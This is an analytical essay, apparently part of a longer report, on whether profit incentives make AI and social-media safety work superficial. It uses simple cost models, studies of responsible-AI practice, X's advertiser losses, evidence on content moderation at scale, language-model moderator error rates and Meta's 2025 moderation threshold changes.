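Externalities, which are costs that fall on others, explain why the safety budget would be too small but not why fixes would be superficial. A company that ignored the same share of every harm would do too little, but it would still spend its small budget where the money prevented the most harm, so its fixes would be partial rather than superficial. The argument that they would be superficial also depends on the claim about visibility.

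#### How much safety a company buys

A simple model shows how large the shortfall could be. Let *s* be what the company spends on safety, in millions of dollars, and let the remaining harm be 100/*s*, also in millions. Doubling the spending halves the harm, so each extra million achieves less than the one before. The company itself pays for a fraction α of the harm through fines, damages or lost customers. This fraction is the internalised share. The company's total cost is

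*s* + α × 100/*s*

One more dollar of safety costs a dollar and saves the company α × 100/*s*² dollars. The company stops spending when these are equal, which gives

*s* = 10√α

| Internalised share α | Safety spending | Remaining harm | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone, company included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 52 |

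A company that pays for all the harm still leaves 10 of it, because preventing more would cost more than it saved. If the company pays for only 4% of the harm, it leaves 50. Its own costs are then 16 lower than those of the company in the top row, but the total cost to everyone, including the company, is 32 higher.

The company spends too little on safety, but it still spends something, so the model does not support "no matter what we do". This result depends partly on the formula, because 100/*s* makes the harm infinite if the company spends nothing. If the remaining harm were 100/(1 + *s*) instead, a company with an α of 0.01 or less would spend nothing. Even then, other people could change the result by raising α. In the original model, a law or a boycott that raised α from 0.04 to 0.25 would cut the harm from 50 to 20.

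Researchers could also reduce the harm without changing α. Suppose they found a better technique that reduced the remaining harm to 25/*s*. A company with an α of 0.25 would then spend only 2.5 and leave a harm of 10, half as much as with the old technique. With the old technique, only a company that paid for all the harm it caused would have reduced the harm to 10.

Unfortunately, the company can try to change α too. Its total cost falls from 10 to 4 if α drops from 0.25 to 0.04. It would therefore pay up to 6 for lawyers, lobbyists or publicity that achieved this, which is more than the 5 it was spending on safety.

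#### Why visible harms get the money

A well-known economic model explains why people neglect what nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays workers per item, they may produce more items of worse quality or take poor care of the machines. In the model, workers dislike effort and care only about the total, not how it is divided between tasks, so a bigger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

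Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employees, but the public has a similar problem with AI companies. Journalists can easily catch a chatbot using a racial slur, but it takes a careful experiment to show that a chatbot rates job applicants lower for their dialect. A company that responds to bad publicity will therefore work on the slurs.

In the spending model, suppose a product does two harms that respond equally well to spending, and the company pays for 25% of the visible one and 1% of the hidden one. It will spend 5 on the visible harm, leaving 20, and 1 on the hidden harm, leaving 100. If it split the same 6 equally, it would leave about 33 of each, or 67 in total instead of 120. Anyone who measured only the visible harm would think the company was doing well.

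There is some direct evidence that companies behave like this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products or work on their safety and fairness. In one study from 2019, staff described instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. In more recent studies, staff said that short deadlines left them time for only surface-level bias checks.

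But superficial work often comes from a lack of training, which more than 120 of the papers reported even among people assigned to this work. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting the information about people's sex, which doesn't work if other data, such as job titles, still reveal it. Others ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding the tests, then used the results to declare the model fair. A profit goal might explain why a company did not pay for better training, but the review cannot show how often that was the reason.

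Hidden harms can also become visible, so a company that expects a leak or a lawsuit in five years has a reason to act now, if its managers plan that far ahead. The claim about visibility is therefore strongest for harms that outsiders will probably never measure.

### Who makes a company pay

Reputation, customers and regulation all raise the internalised share, and safety staff use them as arguments. Deng and colleagues found that appealing to long-term profit and reputation was among the main ways to persuade managers. In two of the studies, teams put more effort into explaining their models' decisions once managers saw that customers wanted explanations. Business customers may be especially demanding, since a bank that buys a lending model has to answer to its own regulators.

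Insurers could help by charging more to cover a dangerous product, but only for harms that the company might be legally liable for. Insurance can also make people careless. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention homeowners who invest too little in preventing fires because their insurer will pay for the damage.

#### Advertisers and X

X is the clearest recent case of a company losing money over weak safety. Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in October 2022, and many advertisers left in protest at its looser standards for harmful content, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's X poised for ad sales gain* (2025). Its ad sales fell from about $4 billion in 2022 (about 90% of its $4.4 billion revenue) to $1.8 billion in 2025.

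The British figures are worse. X's revenue there fell from $282.9 million in 2022 to $39.8 million in 2024, according to *New filings exposing Elon Musk’s financials for X in the U.K* (Lazarus, 2026). X's British company told regulators that large brands had cut their spending over "brand safety, reputation and/or content moderation". A general slump doesn't explain the fall, since Instagram's advertising revenue grew by 24.9% in 2024.

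Moderation caused only part of the loss. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory on X, for which he later apologised, and swore at departing advertisers on stage. Bruce Daisley, who once ran Twitter's European business, also blames Musk's support for far-right parties. A quieter owner with the same moderation rules would probably have lost less.

Under Musk, X sued advertisers instead of trying to win them back by meeting their complaints. Its August 2024 lawsuit accused an advertising industry group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, and several of its members of an illegal boycott. The group closed, saying it could not afford to fight the lawsuit. X added Nestlé, Lego, Shell and others to the lawsuit in February 2025.

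Some advertisers then returned. Jasmine Enberg, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said many might see spending on X as "a cost of doing business" to avoid legal or financial trouble, as quoted in CTV News' *X to report first annual ad revenue growth since Musk's takeover*. Others hoped to please the Trump administration, in which Musk was then a senior adviser. X's ad sales rose by only $116 million in 2025, to a total well below Emarketer's forecast of $2.26 billion.

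In the model's terms, advertisers raised α and X sued to lower it again. That fits the profit argument, but an owner who cared only about money would hardly have insulted the advertisers who supplied most of the company's revenue. A stricter profit goal would probably have led X to moderate more.

Even so, the public cannot rely on advertisers to protect it. Advertisers mainly want to keep their brands away from neo-Nazi posts, so a platform could satisfy many of them by moving the ads and leaving the posts up. This would solve the advertisers' problem, but it would be a superficial fix for everyone else.

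### Competition

Managers who care about safety may still be unable to pay for it. Friedman warned that shareholders could sack an executive who put social aims ahead of profit, and that customers could go to less scrupulous producers.

The model gives a rough idea of the pressure. Suppose two companies each pay for a quarter of the harm they do. One chooses the level of safety that is best for everyone. It spends 10 on safety and 2.5 on its share of the remaining harm, for a total of 12.5. The other maximises profit. It spends 5 on safety and leaves twice as much harm, so its share is 5 and its total is 10. If they charge the same price, the careful company earns 2.5 less.

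A company with large profits can survive this disadvantage, while one with thin margins may lose its investors and leave the market to its careless rival. A law that applied to both the careful company and its rival would remove the disadvantage. Competition could also favour the careful company if customers could tell which product was safer, but they usually can't when the harms are hidden.

Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large technology companies to support work on safety and fairness. In one study from 2021, staff at small companies recognised that they should check their models for bias but were too busy keeping the business alive. These findings count against a simple version of Gebru's claim. Her two examples, Google and Amazon, make a great deal of money and can afford safety teams that a struggling start-up cannot, though they may not let those teams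 change anything.

### What ethics staff can do

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out some of the worst experiences.

Most of those interviewed said that their colleagues were friendly and wanted to help, but they lacked the authority to stop a product launch. A former ethics worker, called Morgan in the study, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised another interviewee's company for racial bias in its algorithms, but the interviewee, a director called Siva, had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams could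 not possibly audit every product.

One interview closely matches the first step of the profit argument. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made money from engagement, meaning how often and how long people used its product. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Meta applied a blunter rule of the same kind when it limited how much revenue its staff could give up to stop scam ads.

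The company's demand for proof also favours harms that are easy to count. Engineers asked ethics staff for a target, such as 80% or 85%, even though there was often no legal or scientific standard. Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend giving the hard-to-measure work to separate people and not judging them by the same numbers. Many technology companies have separate ethics teams, but those teams need to persuade product managers who still have quarterly goals to meet.

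Some staff succeeded anyway. Kate, who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Others found a sympathetic manager or made their tools easier to use. These successes suggest that fairness work can succeed inside a profit-seeking company, though they depended heavily on the individuals involved. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff relied on. James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

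Profit was not the only obstacle. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research that blamed faith in technical solutions and the belief that success in the industry reflects merit, as well as faith in markets. An engineer with those beliefs might dismiss an ethics team even at a non-profit.

#### What has changed since

Conditions have improved in some ways. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found that more companies now have established fairness tests and specialist staff. Some require products to meet risk thresholds before release, which gives staff a rule to cite when they want to delay a launch. A few count good safety documentation towards employees' performance targets.

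Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Managers often resisted it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Staff described burnout, insecure jobs and colleagues who had moved to better-funded work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so hostility to the industry probably doesn't explain these findings. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research is good evidence of how staff experience the work and much weaker evidence of how safe the products are.

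In many of the studies in the review, staff said that justifying safety measures by their effect on profit tended to produce superficial compliance. Managers who accept a safety measure because it protects the brand have little reason to keep it once the brand is safe. Appeals to regulation worked better in companies that already had strong legal departments, where managers were used to taking regulatory risks seriously.

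#### The cost of speaking up

Employees who fail to persuade their managers can go to regulators or the press. Dave, another 2023 interviewee, had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw no protection for himself. Several interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and cited Gebru's departure from Google as an example.

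*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43% to 57% of them, and four people received death threats. Cases that become well known may be unusually dramatic, so these figures are not the odds for a typical employee. American law generally protects public employees better than private ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

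Better protection for whistleblowers could change how a profit-maximising company behaves. Employees know about harms that outsiders cannot measure. If employees could report these harms safely, the harms would be more likely to cost the company money, and even managers who cared only about profit would have a reason to spend more on fixing them.

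## Whether full moderation at scale is impossible

Spending more on safety helps only if the money can buy something that works. This was an assumption of the spending model, in which doubling the budget always halved the harm. According to the industry view that Gebru imitated in 2021, more money can't buy effective moderation for services with billions of posts. If nobody could moderate these services much better than companies already do, a company that cared only about safety would get much the same results as one that cared only about profit, and Gebru's complaint about goals would be much weaker.

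### Masnick's impossibility theorem

Masnick's 2019 essay, *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, gives a fairer version of the view than Gebru's imitation. Masnick argued that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well", because it will always frustrate large parts of the population and never match anyone's idea of the proper level. The title is a play on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows, roughly, that no voting system can be perfect. Masnick gave three informal arguments rather than a mathematical proof like Arrow's.

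People object when a company removes their posts, since they presumably thought the posts were fine. Removing nothing would also annoy many people, because spam and abuse soon fill any unmoderated site. Masnick likes the idea of giving users their own filters, but admits that they lack the time and inclination to keep adjusting them.

Masnick also argues that moderation depends on judgement. A good decision often requires a lot of context, but a company making millions of decisions needs rules, which leave little room for context. Masnick once helped run an hour-long exercise in which moderation specialists at a conference acted as moderators and considered eight cases. They didn't reach a unanimous decision on any of them. A single dissenter prevents unanimity, though, so the result doesn't show how divided they were.

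The last argument is that even a very low error rate produces many mistakes when the volume is large. People were uploading 350 million photos a day to Facebook alone. If the company handled 99.9% of them acceptably, it would still make 350,000 mistakes every day. A journalist could easily find a few of these and ask why Facebook hadn't caught them.

This arithmetic explains why large platforms always get bad press, but it does not show that they moderate worse than small ones. If a thousand services each handled 350,000 photos a day with the same accuracy, each would make 350 mistakes, and the total would be the same. A user's chance of suffering a mistake doesn't depend on how many other users there are.

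Size does make moderation harder in other ways. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, described early online forums where regular members knew each other and the person in charge, and could debate a difficult case together. Large platforms replaced this with a more factory-like process. Users who report a post must reduce their complaint to a category on a menu. A contract worker then judges the post without seeing the conversation around it, and may have only seconds to decide. Such a platform could well make more mistakes per post than a good forum, as well as more in total.

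Masnick was criticising politicians and journalists who expect a standard that nobody could reach. He did not mean to excuse companies that do nothing or could do better.

### Why rare harms are hard to find

The numbers are worse than in Masnick's example because most posts are harmless. Suppose people write 1 billion posts in a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, are harmful. Suppose also that a classifier, which is software that sorts posts into categories, catches 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 950,000 harmful posts and misses 50,000. It also flags 9.99 million of the 999 million harmless posts, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

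In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are harmful, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends heavily on *f*. The table compares the classifier with one that makes one-hundredth as many false positives, and with doing nothing.

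| System | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of all posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 1,000,000 | 0 | – | 99.9% |
| *f* = 1% | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| *f* = 0.01% | 50,000 | 99,900 | 90.5% | 99.99% |

A company that removed nothing would judge 99.9% of posts correctly, more than a company using the first classifier. A high accuracy figure is therefore of very little use for judging a moderation system unless the company also reports how many harmful posts the system missed and how many harmless ones it removed.

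The first classifier would be terrible at censoring posts by itself, but it could still be useful for flagging posts for human review. If each reviewer checks 100 posts an hour for eight hours a day, checking every post would take 1.25 million reviewers. Checking only the flagged posts would take about 13,700, a large staff but one that a rich company could employ.

### Language models as moderators

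Language models can follow a written policy and read a post in context, so they might do better than older filters. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using them for a second opinion, according to Tech Policy Press's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

Recent tests give mixed results. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several models on the same roughly 1,400 items from seven existing test sets. Some items were social media posts and others were requests to chatbots, and about half were harmful.

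| Model | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

These are small models, and two of them are nearly useless because they err in opposite directions. Even the best made many mistakes. At gpt-5.4-mini's error rates, fewer than 1% of the flags in the billion-post example would be correct. That estimate is too pessimistic, because some of the harmless test items were chosen because they look dangerous, and ordinary posts such as holiday photos are much easier to judge. Hu also found that the models' mistakes were concentrated among items they classified with less confidence, so sending those items to human reviewers reduced the errors in the rest, though the size of the reduction varied a lot between models.

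Larger models catch more harmful content. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four collections of comments and conversations. The models caught 92–99% of the harmful items and judged 76–91% of all items correctly. They did less well when asked about one kind of harm at a time. Both often flagged mild swearing, jokes and quotations as offensive language, and GPT-5.2 caught 90% of cases of hostile intent in one collection but only 33% in another. Another language model supplied the reference answers for these narrower tests. Its answers on intent matched human labels about 75% of the time in a check, so some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

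Test collections also contain far more harmful material than real life does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling from all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. To catch most of the hateful tweets, GPT-5.1 also had to flag a great many that were not hateful. Older classifiers had the same trouble, often because they confused hatred of a group with ordinary rudeness. Newer models may do better, but a result from real tweets deserves more weight than a high score on a test collection with an unrealistic share of harmful material.

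People still outperform models in some comparisons. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models that interpret images and text for advertisers, and human reviewers had the best balance of false positives and false negatives in every category. Gemini models caught at least as much as the humans in two categories, but with more false positives.

There is also evidence that better design helps. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that looks up earlier decisions on similar posts and counts them as votes on the new one. On comments from three Reddit communities, 87–90% of its flags were right, and it caught 90–92% of the comments it should have. For a language model given only a few examples, the figures were 65–71% and 67–70%. Earlier decisions can teach a system one community's standards, which a general instruction to remove harmful posts does not convey.

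Better AI therefore removes some of the limits that Masnick and Gillespie described. In 2018 Gillespie considered it practically impossible for a large platform to check every post before publication. Software can now do this in seconds and in many languages, and it can read the whole conversation if the company lets it. But it can't tell whether two strangers are joking when nothing they have written shows it, and making it more capable doesn't settle what a company should do when well-informed people disagree about whether a post is harmful.

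### Disagreement about what is harmful

Some of the disagreement comes from vague rules or careless reading, and training reduces it. But the people who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues were trained and had detailed guidance based on Twitter's written policy. Their agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neither was still only 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

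*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) gives the example of a post saying that "these people" were out of touch with reality and "destroying everything we built". The researchers asked several AI agents, each with a different priority, to judge it. The agents concerned with preventing harm and with community norms favoured removing the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law favoured keeping it. Human judges also disagreed strongly. Knowing who "these people" were might have settled the matter, so even this disagreement may stem partly from missing context.

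People's judgments about what to remove differ partly by demographic group. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the decisions of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. After adjusting for age, education and politics, women wanted to remove 33% of the comments and men 30%. Asian participants wanted to remove 39%.

These seemingly small gaps affect whom moderation protects. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the participants, and measured how much each team would reduce the toxicity that different groups perceived. When they raised the proportion of men on the team from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the American population still protected Black users less than other racial groups. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got as much protection as others only when they made up about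 40% of the moderators, far more than their share of the population.

Outsiders can overestimate harm as well as underestimate it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside a group rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian people did, but rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Both kinds of mistake hurt people. The digital rights group EFF complained in 2019 that platforms had censored LGBTQ+ users for reclaiming words like "dyke", and had locked people out of their accounts for sharing racist messages that they had been sent and wanted to condemn. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), communities differ in their attitudes to reclaimed words, and automated moderation misses these differences.

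Companies often hide such disagreement by training software on the majority's answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends sending disputed posts to people instead and recruiting reviewers from the communities the posts are about. It also warns that this would expose the targets of abuse to more of it.

If 60% of users want a post removed and 40% want it kept, no common rule can satisfy everyone, and the company must disappoint at least 40%. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models a platform that permits a certain range of opinions, and users who leave if they dislike too much of what they see. For some populations, any such range can keep only a limited fraction of the largest group of users who would have tolerated each other. Greater tolerance among users can even make the problem harder. The result applies to simple policies of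 this kind, and doesn't rule out that more sophisticated ones could do better.

These results leave plenty of room for improvement. A company that keeps the post in the 60–40 example disappoints 60% of its users instead of 40%, and could make the same mistake on millions of posts. Personal filters can sometimes avoid the conflict. EFF, for example, suggested letting adults choose whether to see consensual nudity. Filters help much less with a post that reveals someone's home address, because the danger comes from other people reading it.

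### How much better moderation could be

People who say that moderation at scale is impossible may mean that no system can be perfect, that no system can satisfy everyone, or that no system could be much better than today's. The error rates support the first claim, and the experiments on disagreement support the second. But a company that wants to excuse its present results needs to show that it could not do much better, and the evidence for that is poor.

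Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, including several that openly called for mass violence. Users had probably deleted some of the other 20% themselves. Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the old moderation team was still there for about the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Twitter's policy plainly banned calls to kill people for their religion or race.

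Twitter was much better at removing scams and adult content than hateful tweets. After allowing for differences between accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. This could mean that Twitter cared more about scams, or that scammers' accounts were easier to spot. Tonneau and colleagues found that signs of automated accounts explained only part of the difference.

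They then simulated a better system. The classifiers made poor censors, but they were good at ranking, and about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of their scores. In the simulation, software ranks every tweet by

score = estimated hatefulness × log(1 + early engagement)

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Three people then review each tweet, starting with the highest scores. The inclusion of engagement saves a great deal of work, because two-thirds of hateful tweets attracted no engagement in that time and the most popular 11% attracted 80% of it.

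With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about $66 million for tweets in English, or 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. For all eight languages, it would have cost about $400 million, or 7.9% of revenue, and required more than 21,000 moderators. If one person reviewed each tweet instead of three, and worked twice as fast, the cost for all eight languages would fall to 1.3% of revenue.

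The simulation makes some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before many people see it, and it does not count the harmless tweets they would remove by mistake. Its cost estimate includes wages but not managers, offices or the psychological damage of reading hatred all day. The study covers only text, and videos are slower to check. A very profitable company could also spend 7.9% of its revenue more easily than Twitter could. But even if the true cost were twice as high, Twitter could have prevented much more of the harm in English for a small share of its revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had reached the limit of what was possible.

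Facebook has also had moderation failures that have little to do with any limit on what is possible. Internal documents discussed in Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* showed that its software had mistaken videos of mass shootings for paintball games or a trip through a car wash. In 2021 that may have been the best the technology could do. But the same documents showed that in some countries Facebook had no list of racial slurs in the local languages. A company of any size can compile such a list with a few knowledgeable speakers and some time.

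None of this proves that profit caused the failures. Facebook's managers were also worried about removing too many harmless posts, and a non-profit would also have had to balance that error against leaving harmful posts up. But the impossibility of full moderation excuses a company only for the harm that would remain after it had done what it reasonably could.

### Scale as a choice

Some critics reject the industry's assumption that having billions of users is unavoidable. Companies worked hard to attract those users, and Real Life's *war of words* describes growth as the business plan of every major social media company. The same companies chose to let people publish first and to check posts afterwards, if at all.

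In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Gillespie notes that companies cite the size of Facebook and YouTube as the reason they need automated moderation, but replies that even if automation worked, "it is not clear that we should" use it. Gillespie had earlier argued that decisions about offence are value judgements that communities need to debate for themselves. Automated moderation would not give them a say, even if it were perfectly consistent.

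Alex Hanna, then at Google, and Tina Park, an independent researcher, made a broader criticism in *Against Scale* (2020). They objected to "scale thinking", the belief that a good system is one that can keep growing without changing its basic parts. Such a system works best when its users are alike, so it tends to fail people who are unusual. One of their examples is the owner of a hair salon for Black customers in a mostly white college town, who struggled to get her business listed on the review site Yelp.

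Hanna and Park's alternative is mutual aid, in which neighbours help each other directly. During the pandemic, volunteers at Bed-Stuy Strong, a group in Brooklyn, deliberately built software to support relationships between neighbours instead of software that could expand to other cities. The comparison also applies to content moderation, though Hanna and Park were not writing about it. A forum for one neighbourhood can have a moderator who knows that two members who always insult each other are old friends.

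But smaller services would lose things that people value. Someone with a rare disease may have only a handful of fellow patients in their country, and a large network makes them easier to find. Protesters want to reach people who don't already agree with them. Hanna and Park acknowledge the appeal of serving more people with fewer resources, and the group they describe wanted to get food and money to as many people as possible.

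Small services may not be safer either. A big company can pay once for a good classifier and use it everywhere, while a small one may have a single volunteer who isn't always available when abuse starts. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggle more than large companies to support safety work. Splitting Facebook into thousands of forums would let each set rules that suited its members, reducing disagreement within each forum, but some forums would welcome posts that others had banned. EFF is happy for small platforms to moderate more aggressively, provided users have real alternatives.

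Companies can also stay large and give up speed instead. They can delay live video from new accounts, or slow the spread of a post until someone has checked it. Facebook could have waited to promote its service in each new language until it had a list of slurs and enough people who could read the posts. That would have slowed its growth and kept some people waiting for a service they wanted, but it wouldn't have required perfect software or for everyone to agree on what counts as harmful.

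## The trade-offs in moderation and who sets them

Even a company that did everything it reasonably could would make moderation mistakes, but it could choose whether to block more harmless content or let through more harmful content. Somebody has to decide how strict the filter should be, and the best setting depends on whose losses that person counts.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that software gives a post a probability *p* of being harmful. Removing the post is a mistake if it is harmless, and the chance of that is 1 − *p*. Leaving it up is a mistake if it is harmful. If a false positive costs c_FP and a false negative costs c_FN, then on average

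cost of removing the post = (1 − *p*) × c_FP

cost of leaving it up = *p* × c_FN

Removing the post is better when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If leaving up a post that seriously recommends drinking bleach is four times as bad as deleting a joke about it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A post with a 30% chance of being serious should be removed, even though it is probably a joke, because the expected harm is 0.7 from removing it and 1.2 from leaving it up.

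The parent of a gullible teenager might think that leaving up a serious post is nine times as bad as deleting a joke, and so want a post removed if the chance that it is serious is above 10%. A comedian might think the two mistakes equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. If they agreed that a post had a 30% chance of being serious, the parent would remove it and the comedian would leave it up.

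It is also possible to work backwards from a company's threshold to the costs it implies.

| Threshold | Cost of a false positive, if a false negative costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |

This only works if the software's probabilities are accurate, all mistakes of the same kind do equal harm, correct decisions do none, and the company has no third option. Platforms usually have one, such as a warning label. Suppose labelling the bleach joke does a tenth of the damage of deleting it, and labelling the serious post prevents half of the harm. The threshold for a label is then 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5%, so a company can reasonably label many posts that it shouldn't remove. EFF (2025) similarly recommends fact-checking and other tools over censorship for misinformation.

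### Languages, moderators and privacy

A threshold has no effect in a language the software can't process. In 2020, the year civil war broke out in Ethiopia, Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, according to internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. These are the country's two most widely spoken languages, each with tens of millions of speakers. Facebook later said it had added detection in both and hired more people who knew the country. In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts named him and made false accusations against him. His son, who says he reported the posts, is suing Meta in Kenya.

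A classifier for Amharic probably costs at least as much to build as one for German, but Ethiopian users bring in far less advertising money. A company that compares each language's costs with its revenue will therefore serve Ethiopians badly. Moving some of the budget from English to Amharic would lead to more mistakes in English but probably far fewer overall, since the first classifier in a language does more good than a small improvement to an existing one.

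Another trade-off is that users have to accept more mistakes if moderators are to watch less violence. Suppose that either mistake costs $10, while a human reviewer costs $1 per post and is always right. Review is then worthwhile whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%. If looking at the post also does $2 of psychological harm to the reviewer, the range shrinks to between 30% and 70%. A company that leaves this harm out of its accounts has no reason to review fewer posts, especially if it pays as little as Meta's contractor in Nairobi did.

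Meta plans to use less human review over the next few years as its language models take over more of the work, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). This should spare reviewers some of the worst material, but some of them will lose their jobs.

Better detection can also mean less privacy. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026) describes how Messenger, Meta's chat service, warns people when a chat with a new contact looks like a common scam and invites them to share recent messages for an AI check. Asking first respects people's privacy, but someone who trusts a scammer has little reason to accept.

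Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that a scammer hijacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to advertise a cryptocurrency scheme. Mike Lavery, who had worked with her years earlier, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a friend. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before it acted, by which time at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

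Reporting tools give users some control only if the company acts on the reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promise of a reporting tool within two clicks legally binding, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). Easier reporting will achieve little if Meta keeps rejecting most reports.

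### Meta's January 2025 change

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would "tune our content filters to require much higher confidence" before removing anything. He also said that Meta would search automatically only for illegal content and serious violations, and would wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* has the transcript. Raising the threshold meant treating wrongful removals as worse than before, or missed violations as less serious.

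In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items every day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. EFF welcomed the admission that automated moderation had gone wrong, whatever Meta's political motives, and pointed out that some of the mistakes had censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the looser rules to everyone, not just to heated American political topics.

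Mistakes in the United States then halved by the end of March 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Worldwide, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

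These figures leave out the harmful posts that Meta no longer removes. Suppose a company removes 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake. It then raises its threshold and removes only 40, 4 of them by mistake. Its mistakes have fallen by almost three-quarters, and 90% of its removals are now correct, but it removes only 36 harmful posts instead of 85.

Meta publishes an estimate of what it misses, called prevalence, which measures how much of what people see breaks its rules. For most kinds of violation, prevalence hardly changed in early 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, or about one more view in every 10,000. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more.

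| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to detection software |
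| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

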